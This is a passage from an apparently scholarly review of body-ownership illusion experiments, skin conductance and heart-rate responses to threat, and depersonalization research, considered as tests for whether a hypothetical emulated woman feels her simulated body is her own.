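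Petkova and Ehrsson (2008), in *If I Were You*, extended the test to a whole body. They mounted two cameras where a mannequin's eyes would be and sent the pictures to a headset, so that a participant who looked down saw the mannequin's body in place of his own. An experimenter stroked the participant's abdomen and the mannequin's with rods, either in or out of synchrony, and then moved a knife across the mannequin's abdomen as if cutting it. The table gives the results of three such experiments. Each *p* is the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real difference.

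| People | What the team varied | Skin conductance response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Knife or spoon, after synchronous or asynchronous stroking | Larger for the knife after synchronous stroking than for the knife after asynchronous stroking or the spoon after synchronous stroking (*p* = 0.009 and 0.028) |
| 13 | Stroking on the hands or the abdomen, with the knife always at the abdomen | Larger after synchronous stroking in both places (*p* = 0.011 and 0.033) |
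| 12 | A mannequin or a green box of the same size | Larger for the mannequin than for the box after synchronous stroking (*p* = 0.008) |

Comparing the knife with the spoon helps to rule out a reaction to any object that comes close. After asynchronous stroking, the response to the knife was not significantly larger than to the spoon, although ten people are too few to show that there was no difference. The second experiment suggests that the illusion spreads from the stroked part to the rest of the body. When the knife approached the box, synchrony had no significant effect on people's reactions (*p* = 0.819), as expected if the response reflects ownership of something that looks like a body. This conflicts with the earlier report about the table.

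In the last experiment, participants shook hands with an experimenter who wore the cameras on her head. Through the headset they saw her arm reaching out from where their own should have been, and their own body standing opposite. Each pair squeezed hands for two minutes, either in time with each other or out of time, and then a knife came close to one of the two wrists. After squeezing in time, the 20 participants responded more to the knife at the experimenter's wrist than at their own (*p* = 0.002). After squeezing out of time, their responses did not differ significantly. A general fear of knives cannot explain this, since the knife approached a human wrist each time, and one of the wrists was the participant's own.

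### What the asynchronous condition takes away

The comparison between synchronous and asynchronous touch appears in nearly all of these experiments, because a single response can't be interpreted alone. In a simple model, the response has two parts:

response = arousal from seeing this knife approach this body + arousal due to ownership

The first part includes surprise, dislike of knives and concern for anything that looks human. If this part is the same in both conditions, subtracting the asynchronous response from the synchronous one removes it and leaves the effect of the extra ownership that matching touch produces. If the two parts simply add together, a person's terror of knives doesn't make this difference larger.

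The subtraction also removes any ownership that people feel in both conditions. Several of Petkova and Ehrsson's participants still felt a weaker form of the illusion when the squeezes were out of time, presumably because they still saw the experimenter's body from her point of view. The difference between conditions can therefore be small when ownership is strong in both.

Asynchronous touch is also less predictable than synchronous touch. To separate rhythm from location, *Illusory ownership of an invisible body reduces autonomic and subjective social anxiety* (Guterstam, Abdulkarim and Ehrsson, 2015) added a third condition. Participants looked down through a headset at empty space while one brush outlined an invisible body there and another stroked their own. In the added, incongruent condition, the strokes were simultaneous but fell on different body parts and ran in opposite directions.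 A knife then moved towards the invisible abdomen. The 22 participants responded more after matching strokes than after strokes delayed by 1.25 seconds (*p* = 0.01) or incongruent ones (*p* = 0.05). Both tests were one-tailed, so they could detect a difference only in the predicted direction. With a two-tailed test, the second *p* would be about 0.10, so the evidence that timing matters is stronger than the evidence that location does.

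A later experiment on double bodies shows how a control condition can confound the results. In *Double body effect induced by integrating proprioceptive-vestibular and visual information*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2025) had participants stand on a wobbling half-ball and watch two identical avatars wobble exactly as they did. Circular saw blades then flew at both avatars. Participants tended to agree more strongly that both bodies were theirs than in the asynchronous condition, and their skin responses were larger. The team ran four such experiments, one of them with a single avatar, with 40 people in each. The effect sizes for skin conductance ranged from 0.31 to 0.57. But in the asynchronous condition participants stood on the floor. People struggling to keep their balance may well react more to a flying saw blade, whether or not they feel that the avatars' bodies are theirs.

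A fifth experiment, with 36 people, largely avoids this problem. One avatar moved with the participant while the other did not, and a blade flew at one of them. Responses were larger when it flew at the avatar that moved with the participant (*p* = 0.027). They were just as large when both avatars moved with the participant and the blade flew at one at random. If ownership had been switching between the two bodies, the blade should have flown at the one that didn't feel like the participant's own about half the time, and the average response should have been smaller.

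### Losing one's own body

Most of these experiments test whether people can come to feel that a new body is theirs. The staff looking after an emulated woman would want to know whether she had stopped feeling that her own body is hers. Tacikowski and Ehrsson describe an experiment that comes closer to testing this. Sixty-six people took part in pairs of friends. They lay on beds and wore headsets that showed either their own body or their friend's, as if they were looking down at it. They saw each touch on the body either as they felt it or three seconds later. At intervals, experimenters made stabbing movements towards both friends' abdomens with mock knives.

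When participants saw their own body and the touches were late, they reported less ownership of it and responded less to the knife than when sight and touch matched. They could still recognise the body as their own. Knowing that a body is one's own therefore does not guarantee a full response to a threat, so a threat test is useful for an emulated woman who knows that she has only one body.

By analogy, a laboratory that suspected her touch signals were late could compare her response before and after correcting them. But the experiment shows only that a group's average response falls when sight and touch are three seconds apart, which is nine times her lag.

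### When skin responses and ratings disagree

Hapuarachchi and colleagues found no such effect of synchrony. Their 24 participants, all men, reached for virtual targets with an avatar whose elbows bent either normally or backwards. The avatar moved either in time with them or one second late. After five minutes, a knife stabbed its forearm. Synchrony greatly increased ratings of ownership for both avatars, but neither synchrony (*p* = 0.073) nor the direction in which the elbows bent had a significant effect on skin conductance.

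The team suggest that the knife may have seemed to threaten the participant's real body in every condition, because it appeared in front of him and moved towards him. If so, the response had little to do with the avatar. The same could happen in many experiments where the virtual body is in the same place as the real one. It would also happen to an emulated woman if she felt she was inside a body that did not seem to be hers.

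Synchrony could also raise ratings and skin responses for different reasons. One test is whether the people who report the most ownership also have the largest skin responses. In the four conditions that Hapuarachchi and colleagues tested, the correlations between ownership ratings and skin responses ranged from −0.34 to 0.02. The correlation for the normal avatar in the synchronous condition was −0.20, but with only 24 people, the true value could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.55 and 0.23. A strong positive relationship is therefore unlikely, but a weak one is possible. Castro and colleagues cite three other studies that found no correlation between skin responses and ratings, although they also cite research in which spontaneous fluctuations in skin conductance increased with ownership.

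Skin conductance may be related to ownership even if the correlation between them is low. People differ in how readily they sweat and in how they use rating scales, and both differences would hide a real connection. They would also make one person's score hard to interpret.

Guterstam and colleagues provide some evidence of how consistent a person's result is. They threatened an invisible body and a mannequin in front of the same 21 people, and calculated how much synchrony increased each person's response for each body. The correlation between the two increases was 0.42. If this were the test's reliability, one person's score would have to change by about 2.1 standard deviations for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The true reliability may be higher, because the two bodies differed, but the test would have to be far more consistent than this to detect a moderate change in an emulated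 woman.

### Surprise, empathy and imagination

People can also sweat because they see somebody else in danger. Ma and Hommel (2013), in *The virtual-hand illusion*, note that brain research has found emotional responses to threats against other people, whether or not the observer feels any ownership. They proposed that the severity of the event might matter, so a knife could provoke a response where a ball would not. In Guterstam and colleagues' comparison, people responded more to a knife near the mannequin than near the invisible body, and synchrony did not significantly change the size of this difference. Some of the response may therefore come from seeing a human figure under attack.

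The third-arm illusion provides better evidence that ownership itself can contribute to the reaction. Participants see both the rubber hand and their real hand, and can feel that they have an extra one. *The Illusion of Owning a Third Arm* (2011) describes a test on 44 people, who responded more to a threat to the rubber hand after synchronous brushing than after asynchronous brushing (*p* = 0.001). Synchrony made no significant difference when the experimenters threatened the real hand. If synchronous brushing had just made people more excitable, it should have increased both responses.

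Surprise is harder to rule out as an explanation for the reaction. Grechuta and colleagues had 24 students play virtual air hockey with virtual arms that followed their own. For half of them, the surroundings changed between shots. For example, the moon replaced the sun, the benches rotated, or the clock ran backwards. At the end, a knife fell on the virtual right hand. The group in the stable world reported more ownership, pulled the hand away faster, and averaged 2.58 skin responses after the knife appeared, compared with 1.83 in the unstable world.

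The researchers conclude that the brain treats the body as less certain when the environment is unpredictable. It is just as plausible that people who have watched the moon replace the sun are less surprised by a falling knife. The statistical evidence is also weaker than the paper reports, because with 12 people in each group, its test statistic (*U* = 41) corresponds to a *p* of about 0.07, not 0.003. If the effect is real, a fault in an emulated woman's room could reduce her response in a test meant to check her body.

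Imagination alone can also increase the response. In *Observing Virtual Arms that You Imagine Are Yours* (2008), Hägni, Eng and colleagues showed two groups the same virtual arms catching balls on a monitor. They told one group just to watch and the other to imagine that the arms were theirs. The second group had a stronger skin response to an unexpected threat. An emulated woman who was trying hard to accept her new body might therefore respond strongly to the knife before she felt that the body was hers.

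### Repeated threats and people who don't respond

The knife becomes less frightening each time. In the experiment with friends, participants faced it 12 times, three times in each condition. Tacikowski and Ehrsson found that their statistical model fitted the responses much better when it included a term equal to 1/*n* for the *n*th threat. On that curve, the part of the response that fades halves by the second threat and falls to a twelfth by the last, so most of the fading happens over the first few threats.

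Researchers deal with this in different ways, each with a drawback. Grechuta and colleagues threatened each person only once, so they could not compare the same person in two conditions. *Impact of visuomotor feedback on the embodiment of virtual hands* (2020) reports its skin conductance results as preliminary because each condition included only one threat. Hapuarachchi and colleagues ended each of eight sessions with the knife, so some participants may have got used to it before the experiment ended.

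Fading would complicate comparisons between an emulation and the original person, because the living woman would always take the test first and her emulation would remember it. If the emulation responded less, the staff might suspect that her simulated body no longer felt like hers, when she had merely seen the knife before. Researchers can vary the order of conditions with living volunteers, but nobody could test the emulation before the scan.

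Some people also give no usable response. In their last experiment, Liang and colleagues excluded 13 of 49 people because their skin conductance showed no response or because the equipment lost the signal. They do not report how many they excluded for each reason. An emulated woman who didn't respond might be someone whose skin conductance showed no response in life either, and the staff could find out only from a recording made during her life.

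### Heart rate and skin temperature

Heart rate might reveal what skin conductance misses. People's hearts tend to slow for a few seconds when they look at something unpleasant. Slater and colleagues used this in an experiment with 24 men, who wore a headset and saw a girl sitting in a virtual room with a woman standing beside her. Half of the men then saw the room through the girl's eyes, with her body in place of their own, and the other half saw it from a metre to her left. The team also varied whether the girl's head moved with the participant's, and whether he felt a stroke on his shoulder at the moment the woman stroked the girl's. After about seven minutes, each man's viewpoint rose to the ceiling, and from there he saw the woman slap the girl three times.

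Heart rate slowed more during the slaps in the men who had been seeing from the girl's viewpoint (*p* = 0.034). The timing of the strokes had no significant effect on heart rate, and neither perspective nor stroking significantly affected skin conductance. Slater and colleagues suggest that anyone would be aroused by seeing a person slapped, but that men who had been in the girl's place found it more unpleasant. This is plausible, but seeing from the girl's viewpoint for seven minutes may also make a man sympathise with her more, without making him feel that her body is his.

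Men who rated the girl's body more strongly as their own also showed more heart slowing. The correlation was 0.39 during the slaps and 0.61 when the viewpoint came back down, and there was no significant correlation with any rating at either of two comparison moments. Still, the team calculated 32 correlations from 24 men. Perspective affected both the ratings and heart slowing, so the two could have correlated even if neither depended on the other.

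Guterstam and colleagues interpreted heart rate in the opposite way, treating a faster heart as a sign of stress. After the brushing, participants looked up and saw 11 serious-looking strangers staring at them, in a film they took for a live view. Average heart rate over the next 13 seconds was lower when participants had the illusion of an invisible body than when they had the illusion of owning a mannequin's body (*p* = 0.03). After asynchronous brushing, heart rate did not differ significantly between the two bodies. But the direct test of whether synchrony changed the effect of the body was not significant, and the team excluded 6 of the 29 participants because of faulty recordings.

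A strong reaction can be a slower heart rate just after a slap or a faster one in front of an audience. Researchers would have to predict the direction of the change before looking at the data, or they could count almost any change as a sign of ownership. Castro and colleagues also cite research in which the rubber hand illusion, without a threat, changed neither average heart rate nor heart rate variability.

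Skin temperature once seemed more promising, because measuring it doesn't require frightening anyone. Several teams found that a participant's real hand cooled slightly while he felt that the rubber hand was his. One explanation was that the brain partly disowned the real hand and regulated it less. Castro and colleagues cite four studies that reported this cooling and four that did not confirm it. They also cite a study in which a histamine injection caused a larger reaction in the "disowned" arm, which would fit that explanation.

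The cooling may be real even though only half of the studies found it. A hand's temperature also changes with the room and with how long someone has been sitting still, so a study could easily miss a small effect or find one by chance. But a marker that appears so inconsistently is of little use for testing one person. In an emulated woman, the hand's temperature would also depend on how the engineers had modelled its blood flow, and she could feel that the hand was somebody else's even if it stayed warm.

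## Do depersonalized people react less to threat?

If depersonalization dampens fear itself, an emulated woman could watch a knife approach her arm, hardly sweat, and still feel that the arm was hers. The staff would then be wrong to conclude that she had lost her sense of owning it. Several teams have found weak skin conductance responses in depersonalized people. Others have found normal or even strong ones, partly because the studies used different comparison groups.

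### Two accounts of emotional numbness

Many people with depersonalization complain that they feel no emotion, although they seem to express emotions normally. In 1998 Sierra and Berrios proposed that these people's brains actively suppress emotion. On this account, once anxiety passes a threshold, part of the right prefrontal cortex inhibits the amygdala and the anterior insula, regions that help turn an emotional reaction into a conscious feeling. This might help someone escape from a burning car by keeping her alert without panic. Depersonalization would become a disorder if the threshold were too low or the brain overestimated ordinary dangers. If this theory is right, people with the disorder should sweat less than others at the sight of something unpleasant, but react normally, or faster than normal, to a sudden noise.

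In the rival account, the brain predicts the signals that will arrive from inside the body, such as the heartbeat, and from the outside world. If it integrates the two poorly, a person's body and surroundings may feel unreal. This account is less definite about how much a depersonalized person should sweat when threatened. She might react less to a knife because her arm no longer seemed part of her, or react normally without recognising her reaction as fear. *The Depersonalized Brain*, by Dewe, Watson and colleagues, treats the two accounts as complementary. A weak skin response would fit either, but a normal one in someone who reported feeling nothing would be easier to explain by poor integration.

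### A needle in the hand

Dewe and colleagues tested whether the reaction to a threat is weaker in people who are prone to depersonalization but have no psychiatric diagnosis. They recruited 90 people, mostly young women, who answered the Cambridge scale's items on anomalous body experience and alienation from surroundings. The experimenter told each participant that the blood draw would be fake, then put on gloves, wiped the participant's left hand and pressed a syringe against it. The needle slid back into the syringe, so it seemed to enter the skin, and fake blood filled the tube as the experimenter pulled the plunger. The participant then watched the same procedure on another volunteer, who sat beside the participant in one condition and opposite in the other.

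The analysis covered 73 people. Each figure below is the correlation between a score on the scale and the size of the skin response, so a negative figure means that people with more symptoms tended to react less.

| Whose hand the needle seemed to enter | Anomalous body experience | Alienation from surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own | −0.37 | −0.18 |
| A person beside her | −0.05 | −0.29 |
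| A person opposite her | −0.13 | −0.35 |

Only the correlations of −0.37, −0.29 and −0.35 were significant. Dewe and colleagues conclude that people prone to depersonalization suppress their reactions to threats against themselves, while people prone to derealization suppress their reactions to threats against others. The evidence for this division is weaker than the table suggests, because a significant correlation next to a non-significant one does not show that the two differ. Williams's test, which compares two correlations from the same people, gives *p* values of about 0.11, 0.05 and 0.07 for the three rows. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 14 percent of the variation in people's responses, so one woman's weak response would not show that she was depersonalized.

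The team also recorded skin conductance for a minute before each needle appeared. People with high scores had about as many spontaneous fluctuations as anyone else. Dewe and colleagues take this as evidence that depersonalization doesn't reduce every skin response, and that anxious anticipation doesn't trigger the suppression. But they had already excluded 16 people who had fewer than two fluctuations a minute in at least one condition, who may have included those with the most general suppression. They also measured the size of each response relative to the same person's other responses, so they could not detect an equal reduction in all of them.

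### Unpleasant pictures

Patients with depersonalization disorder provide a more direct test of the suppression account. *Autonomic Response in Depersonalization Disorder* (Sierra, Senior and colleagues, 2002) compared 15 patients with at least two years of continuous symptoms, 15 healthy people and 11 patients with anxiety disorders. An experimenter first clapped without warning near each person's ear and asked them to take a deep breath, both of which make most people sweat. Everyone then looked at 15 pictures on a television. The table gives the average skin conductance responses in microsiemens.

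| | Depersonalization | Healthy | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant pictures | 0.017 | 0.074 | 0.103 |
| Pleasant pictures | 0.017 | 0.051 | 0.056 |
| Neutral pictures | 0.009 | 0.032 | 0.038 |
| Clap or deep breath | 0.261 | 0.240 | 0.350 |

The patients' responses to unpleasant pictures were less than a quarter of the healthy group's. Their responses to the clap and the deep breath were normal in size and began sooner, after 1.6 seconds on average instead of 2.3. Sierra and Berrios's account predicts this pattern in people who are alert but emotionally numb. The pattern is also a serious problem for the threat test, because the pictures did not threaten the patients' bodies, and so a lack of ownership can't explain why the patients hardly responded to them.

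It is less clear that the suppression is specific to unpleasant things. The patients' responses to pleasant and neutral pictures were also only about a third of the healthy group's. With 15 people in each group, a real difference in those responses could easily fail to reach significance.

Medford, Sierra and colleagues (2016), in *Emotional Experience and Awareness of Self*, found further signs of a general reduction. They scanned the brains of 14 patients and 25 healthy people while they looked at alternating blocks of unpleasant and neutral pictures. Nine measures of skin conductance, covering the whole session and the first block of each kind, were all lower in the patients, five of them significantly. The measures overlap and the tests were one-tailed, so this is weaker evidence than nine independent results in the same direction. The differences were clearest in the neutral block, where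 there was nothing unpleasant to suppress.

The brain scans fit the suppression account better. While viewing unpleasant pictures, the patients had more activity than the healthy group in part of the right prefrontal cortex. The healthy group's right anterior insula also responded to the pictures, but the patients' response there did not reach the threshold. Ten patients had a second scan after taking the drug lamotrigine, and five had improved by at least 30 percent on the state version of the Cambridge scale. These five had more activity in the left anterior insula than the other five, but the improved patients' insula activity did not change significantly between their two scans.

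Their skin responses had not changed significantly either, and did not differ from those of the patients who had not improved. Medford and colleagues suggest that skin responses may be among the last things to return to normal, but with five people in each group, they could have detected only a very large difference. If skin responses do recover late, a laboratory could repair a simulated body, relieve the woman's depersonalization, and still see no improvement in her reaction to the knife.

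### Anxious and depressed comparison groups

Michal, Koechel and colleagues (2013), in *Depersonalization Disorder*, compared 22 patients with depersonalization disorder to 15 patients who had other disorders but were just as anxious and depressed. Everyone listened with closed eyes to six-second sounds that were pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. The depersonalized patients, whom the researchers had expected to respond weakly, had larger skin responses than the other patients. They also responded more to unpleasant sounds than to pleasant ones, while the other patients' responses hardly varied. Yet the depersonalized patients rated the unpleasant sounds as less unpleasant than the other patients did.

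The choice of comparison group probably explains much of the conflict. Anxious people tend to have strong skin responses, and Michal and colleagues cite research suggesting that depressed people have weak ones. A depersonalized patient with ordinary responses would therefore show weaker responses than a group with panic disorder and stronger responses than a group with depression. Michal and colleagues judged that their depersonalized patients responded much as healthy people do.

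Michal and colleagues also point out that earlier studies had not always found a difference between depersonalized and healthy people. In *Autonomic response in the perception of disgust and happiness in depersonalization disorder*, Sierra, Senior and colleagues (2006) recorded skin responses to facial expressions in 16 patients, 15 healthy people and 15 patients with anxiety disorders. According to Michal and colleagues, the depersonalized patients did not differ significantly from the healthy group. In another experiment they describe, patients and healthy people reached similar peaks of skin conductance during a frightening film, but the patients' conductance stayed high after it ended.

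Comparison groups can't explain all the results, because the 2002 and 2016 experiments found weaker responses than in healthy people. Sounds may also be harder to ignore than pictures, since people can look away from a picture. The mismatch between ratings and skin responses in Michal's patients suggests that some depersonalized people react to unpleasant things without feeling the reaction, as the predictive account allows. In the 2002 experiment, by contrast, the patients both responded less to the unpleasant pictures and rated them as less arousing.

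Comparing a person with herself avoids having to find the right group. Sierra and colleagues describe an old observation by Lader and Wing, who were recording an anxious patient's skin conductance when an episode of depersonalization began. The signal had been fluctuating, as is typical in anxiety, but then it went flat and the patient's pulse slowed. This is only one patient, but a laboratory would want the same kind of comparison for an emulated person, and could record her skin responses when she felt detached and again when she didn't.

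### Blood pressure and a mirror

If the brain suppressed the whole sympathetic nervous system, blood pressure should rise less under stress too. In *Abnormal cardiovascular sympathetic and parasympathetic responses to physical and emotional stimuli*, Owens, David and colleagues (2015) tested 14 patients and 16 healthy people. When participants held one hand in an ice pack for up to three minutes, average systolic pressure rose by about 12 mmHg in the healthy group and fell by about 12 in the patients. Squeezing a handgrip raised diastolic pressure by 16 mmHg in the healthy group but only 3 in the patients.

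These results look like suppression, but others from the same participants do not. The patients' hearts sped up in response to the cold, while those of the healthy group slowed slightly. When unpleasant pictures appeared among others, the patients' diastolic pressure rose instead of falling. A laboratory could therefore find a weak or strong reaction in the same patient, depending on what it measured. The patients were also much more anxious than the healthy group, and Owens and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of anxiety from those of depersonalization.

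Among people with more complex dissociative disorders, the gap between feeling and bodily reaction can be very wide. In *The enemy in the mirror* (Schäflein, Sattel and colleagues, 2018), 18 patients and 18 healthy people looked at their own faces in a mirror for two minutes at a time. On a scale from 0 to 10, the patients' average stress rating rose from 4.4 after a relaxation exercise to 7.1 at the mirror, while the healthy group's stayed near zero. Some patients felt an urge to smash the mirror. Yet the average interval between heartbeats shortened by only about 15 milliseconds in both groups, and other measures of sympathetic and parasympathetic activity did not differ between the groups once the team adjusted for baseline differences.

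Schäflein and colleagues call this a blunted reaction. It is smaller than one would expect from people in such distress, but the study had no group of equally distressed people without dissociation to show what a normal reaction would be. All of the patients also had post-traumatic stress disorder, most had problems with memory or identity, and 44 percent took antidepressant or neuroleptic drugs, so the result may not apply to someone whose only complaint is that her body feels unreal. Still, it is a reason not to treat a steady heartbeat as proof that a person who reports distress isn't suffering.

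### Depersonalization and the full-body illusion

These experiments all measured reactions to events rather than changes in body ownership. Two experiments at Hiroshima University tested whether people prone to depersonalization are less likely to take on a virtual body. *Top-Down Influence Leads to a Reduced Sense of Body Ownership* (Yamamoto and Nakao, 2022) reports the first, which analysed results from 27 men, eight of whom scored above the usual cut-off on the Cambridge scale. In a virtual version of the full-body illusion, each man felt strokes on his back for 90 seconds, either in time with those he saw on an avatar's back or in the opposite direction. A knife then stabbed the avatar.

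The team measured the illusion by how much larger the skin response was after matching strokes than after mismatched ones. Before some rounds, they told the men to regard the avatar as their own body. In those rounds, men with higher depersonalization scores showed a weaker illusion (rank correlation −0.42, *p* = 0.035). Yamamoto and Nakao suggest that people prone to depersonalization think badly of their own bodies, so thinking of the avatar as their own makes it harder for them to accept. But in an earlier rubber hand experiment they cite, people with high depersonalization scores agreed more strongly that the rubber hand felt like theirs, though they may also agree more readily with odd statements in general.

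The finding did not hold up well in *The manipulation of top-down interpretation as one's symptomatic body* (Yamamoto and Nakao, 2024), where the same correlation among 27 men was −0.02. In some rounds, the men had to imagine that the avatar was their own body with a stomach ache. The researchers suspected that this had affected later rounds, so they looked separately at the 13 men who had received the plain instruction first. The correlation in this group was −0.52, but its 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.88 to 0.19. Among the other 14, it was 0.40. The researchers' explanation is possible, but splitting a small sample after the main result has failed often produces a correlation by chance.

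The stomach ache instruction had a clearer effect. Matching strokes no longer increased the skin response to the knife, although they still increased ratings of the illusion. Yamamoto and Nakao trust the skin responses more, because the men could easily guess from the instruction how they were expected to answer the questionnaire. But imagining a stomach ache takes effort, which may have distracted the men from the strokes or the knife.

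Even a reliable correlation would not show that depersonalized people feel less ownership. Subtracting one response from another removes general suppression only if it lowers both by the same amount. If it halves them, responses of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.3 and 0.2, and the difference falls from 0.2 to 0.1 even though the change in ownership is the same. Yamamoto and Nakao adjusted for each man's average response in the rounds without instructions, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

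### Four reasons for a weak response

Suppose the woman in the virtual bedroom hardly reacts when a knife approaches her simulated arm. The arm may not feel like hers, or her brain may be suppressing her emotions. She may be calm because she knows the staff can repair the arm, or she may have seen the knife too often. The staff should first clap behind her and ask her to take a deep breath. If neither produces a skin response, her simulated body may be unable to produce one, and the knife test would be uninformative.

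If she does respond, three further tests could help distinguish the four explanations. The table shows the results we would expect if each explanation alone were true. These predictions are inferences from research on living people, and nobody has tried the whole set of tests even on them.

| Why she hardly reacts to the knife | Knife near another emulated person's arm | Unpleasant pictures | A new threat to her own arm, such as a flame |
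|---|---|---|---|
| The arm doesn't feel like hers | Normal | Normal | Weak |
| Her brain is suppressing emotion | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| She knows that simulated arms are easy to repair | Weak | Normal | Weak |
| She has got used to the knife | Weak | Normal | Normal |

"Normal" would have to mean normal for her, so the staff would need recordings of the same tests from before the scan. They could also check whether she is calm by asking how dangerous the knife seems, or by threatening damage she knows they can't undo. The second method would be hard to justify ethically.

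In practice, the patterns would be less clear because more than one explanation can be true at once. For example, a depersonalized woman who has seen the knife ten times might have two or three reasons not to react.

Dewe's results also raise the possibility that some people suppress only their reactions to threats against themselves. Skin conductance could not distinguish such a person from someone who felt that the arm belonged to somebody else. The staff would have to ask her separately whether the arm felt like hers and whether she had felt afraid.

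## What could be read directly from an emulated brain and its simulated body?

The engineers might not have given the woman in the virtual bedroom sweat glands or a heart, because she can think and talk without them. But sweating is only the last step in a chain, and the staff could still record the earlier steps. Doing so in a living person means pushing a needle into a nerve or picking up faint voltages through the skull, whereas in an emulation the staff could record any signal the model computes.

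### Sweat glands, nerve commands and the cortex

When a living person sees a knife coming, activity passes from the cortex and amygdala to the hypothalamus and brainstem, then down the spinal cord to the sympathetic nerves, where bursts of impulses activate the sweat glands. Engineers could simulate this whole chain, simulate it only as far as the nerve impulses, or record only cortical activity.

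| What the staff record | What the emulation must include | What they could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Sweating or heartbeat | The brain, brainstem and spinal cord, and working models of the organs | Ordinary recordings from her life |
| Commands to the organs | The brain and brainstem, and the spinal cord if the staff want the bursts that would reach the skin | Needle recordings from living people |
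| Cortical activity | The cortex, the deeper regions connected to it, and realistic signals from the simulated body | Scalp recordings from her life, after calculating what electrodes on her head would have picked up |

A simulated sweat gland would not have to be elaborate. Researchers often assume that a nerve burst of a given size always produces the same skin response, and that the responses to successive bursts add up:

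skin response at time *t* = sum over all bursts of (size of burst) × *h*(*t* − time of burst)

Here *h* is the rise and fall in conductance that follows one burst of standard size. Gerster, Namer and colleagues (2017), in *Testing a linear time invariant model for skin conductance responses*, tested this rule on recordings from four women. Experimenters had numbed each woman's arm with an injection in the armpit, to block commands from the brain to the hand, and then stimulated a nerve at the wrist. The rule accounted for about 95 percent of the variation in skin conductance at rates below 0.6 pulses a second. At higher rates, the responses no longer simply added up.

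The staff could therefore record the commands and calculate how much the woman would have sweated, using an *h* that they had fitted to her skin before the scan. They might get a better signal than from a living person, because they could record the sweat fibres alone. When Gerster and colleagues recorded from a nerve instead of stimulating it, the rule explained less of the variation, possibly because the needle also picked up fibres that control blood vessels and hairs.

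Recording commands may also reveal reactions that measurements of the organs miss. In *Autonomic markers of emotional processing*, Brown, James and colleagues (2012) put needle electrodes into a leg nerve in ten people, who looked at two-minute blocks of neutral pictures, erotica or mutilated bodies. Both kinds of emotional picture increased the number of bursts of nerve activity, while sweating, heart rate and blood pressure did not change significantly. But the comparison with sweating is imperfect, because the team measured sweating on the hand and nerve activity in the leg, and the bursts included commands to blood vessels. With ten people, they could also have missed a moderate change in sweating. The commands are also no less ambiguous than sweat, since bursts increased about as much for erotica as for mutilation.

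The staff would need to know where to record, and the emulation would need to include those regions. A model of the cortex alone would send no commands to the skin. *Functional Imaging of the Human Brainstem during Somatosensory Input and Autonomic Output* describes an experiment that combined nerve recording with brain scans in 13 people. When emotional pictures increased the nerve activity, activity also changed in the amygdala, thalamus, cerebellum and pons (part of the brainstem), among other regions.

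Leaving out the organs also removes the signals they send back to the brain. Sedeño, Couto and colleagues (2014), in *How Do You Feel when You Can't Feel Your Body?*, compared a 23-year-old man who had depersonalization-derealization disorder with five healthy men. He was worse at tapping a key in time with his heartbeat. Regions of his brain were also less strongly connected than theirs while he attended to his heartbeat and breathing, but not while he counted the scanner's noises or let his mind wander. He also had two anxiety disorders, and one patient can't show what is typical. Still, an emulated woman without a heart would fail the tapping test however normal her brain was, and a scan during the heartbeat task would be uninformative because she would have no heartbeat to attend to.

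Cortical recordings avoid some of these problems but have others. Scalp electrodes mostly pick up currents produced when large groups of neurons receive signals at the same time. If the model tracked only when each neuron fired, the engineers would have to estimate those currents before comparing her brain activity with recordings from her life.

### Where is the hand, and when did the light come on?

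Some simpler tests require no access to the brain, and the participant doesn't have to report what she feels. To measure proprioceptive drift, experimenters ask her where her hand is. In Botvinick and Cohen's original experiment, as *Embodiment of an artificial limb in mice* describes it, participants closed their eyes and used their free hand to locate the hidden one. After synchronous stroking, they judged it to be closer to the rubber hand.

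The staff could put a false hand beside the woman's simulated one, or show her own hand a few centimetres from where the signals from her joints and muscles place it. They would know the hand's position exactly, since the body model computes it. It would be harder to interpret the drift, which is the shift in where she judges her hand to be towards the hand she sees. If the engineers had modelled the joint signals poorly, she would have to rely on sight, and the drift would be large. A large drift could therefore be a sign of a bad body model, though researchers in a rubber hand experiment might take it for strong ownership. Drift can also occur in living people who feel no ownership of the hand, so it would be more useful for checking her position sense than for finding out whether the hand feels like hers.

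Psychologists can measure implicit agency, the sense of control that people have without thinking about it, by asking them to judge a time interval. When people press a button and a light comes on shortly afterwards, they tend to judge the interval to be shorter than if somebody else had pushed their finger down. This shortening is called intentional binding. It looks well suited to studying depersonalization, because people with the condition often say that they know they are in control but don't feel it.

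Ciaunica, Ayache and colleagues (2024) tested this online in *Explicit and implicit sense of agency in depersonalisation experiences*. They screened 868 people and analysed results from 46 who scored above 50 on the Cambridge scale and 47 who scored below 20. Participants pressed the space bar, heard a tone between 100 and 900 milliseconds later, and judged the interval. In a comparison condition, they judged the interval between two tones. The high scorers were expected to show less binding, but they averaged 10 milliseconds and the low scorers averaged 8, and results varied very widely within both groups. The groups also did not differ significantly overall in how much control they reported.

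The high scorers did make larger errors when they judged the interval between two tones, which suggests that depersonalization may affect the sense of time. This evidence is weak, because the test (*p* = 0.044) treated five measurements from each person as if they came from five people. The groups also differed in age and sex, and everyone pressed the key as soon as a dot turned green, so the action was hardly spontaneous. But the main result is still a warning that people can often feel detached from themselves while showing ordinary binding.

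An avatar's behaviour may matter more. In *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, Mariano, Stanco and colleagues (2026) had students in headsets use a button to switch on a virtual light bulb, which lit up 200, 400 or 600 milliseconds after the press. The student pressed the button in half of the trials, and an experimenter pushed the student's finger onto it in the other half. One group of 35 had an avatar whose hands never moved. Another 35 had an avatar that moved with them, and they watched it in a virtual mirror for five minutes before they began.

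Both groups reported a much stronger sense of having caused the light to come on when they pressed the button themselves. Binding appeared only in the group whose avatar moved, and only at 200 milliseconds. At 600 milliseconds it was reversed in both groups: the interval seemed shorter when the experimenter did the pushing. In the group with the moving avatar, binding was not significantly correlated with ownership ratings.

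If the result is right, an emulated woman could truthfully say she was in control even while an indirect test detected a fault in the link between her movements and her body. But Mariano and colleagues acknowledge that the mirror and the way of entering answers also differed between the groups. The evidence for a difference between the groups at 200 milliseconds is also weak, with a *p* of about 0.08 by a rough calculation from the published statistics.

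The two studies also disagree about when binding occurs. Ciaunica and colleagues found it only at 500 milliseconds or more, where Mariano and colleagues found none or the reverse. The studies differed in their comparison conditions, their stimuli (tones or lights) and their answer scales, any of which might explain the conflict. Some researchers doubt that the effect has much to do with intention, and think it may arise whenever people see one event as the cause of another.

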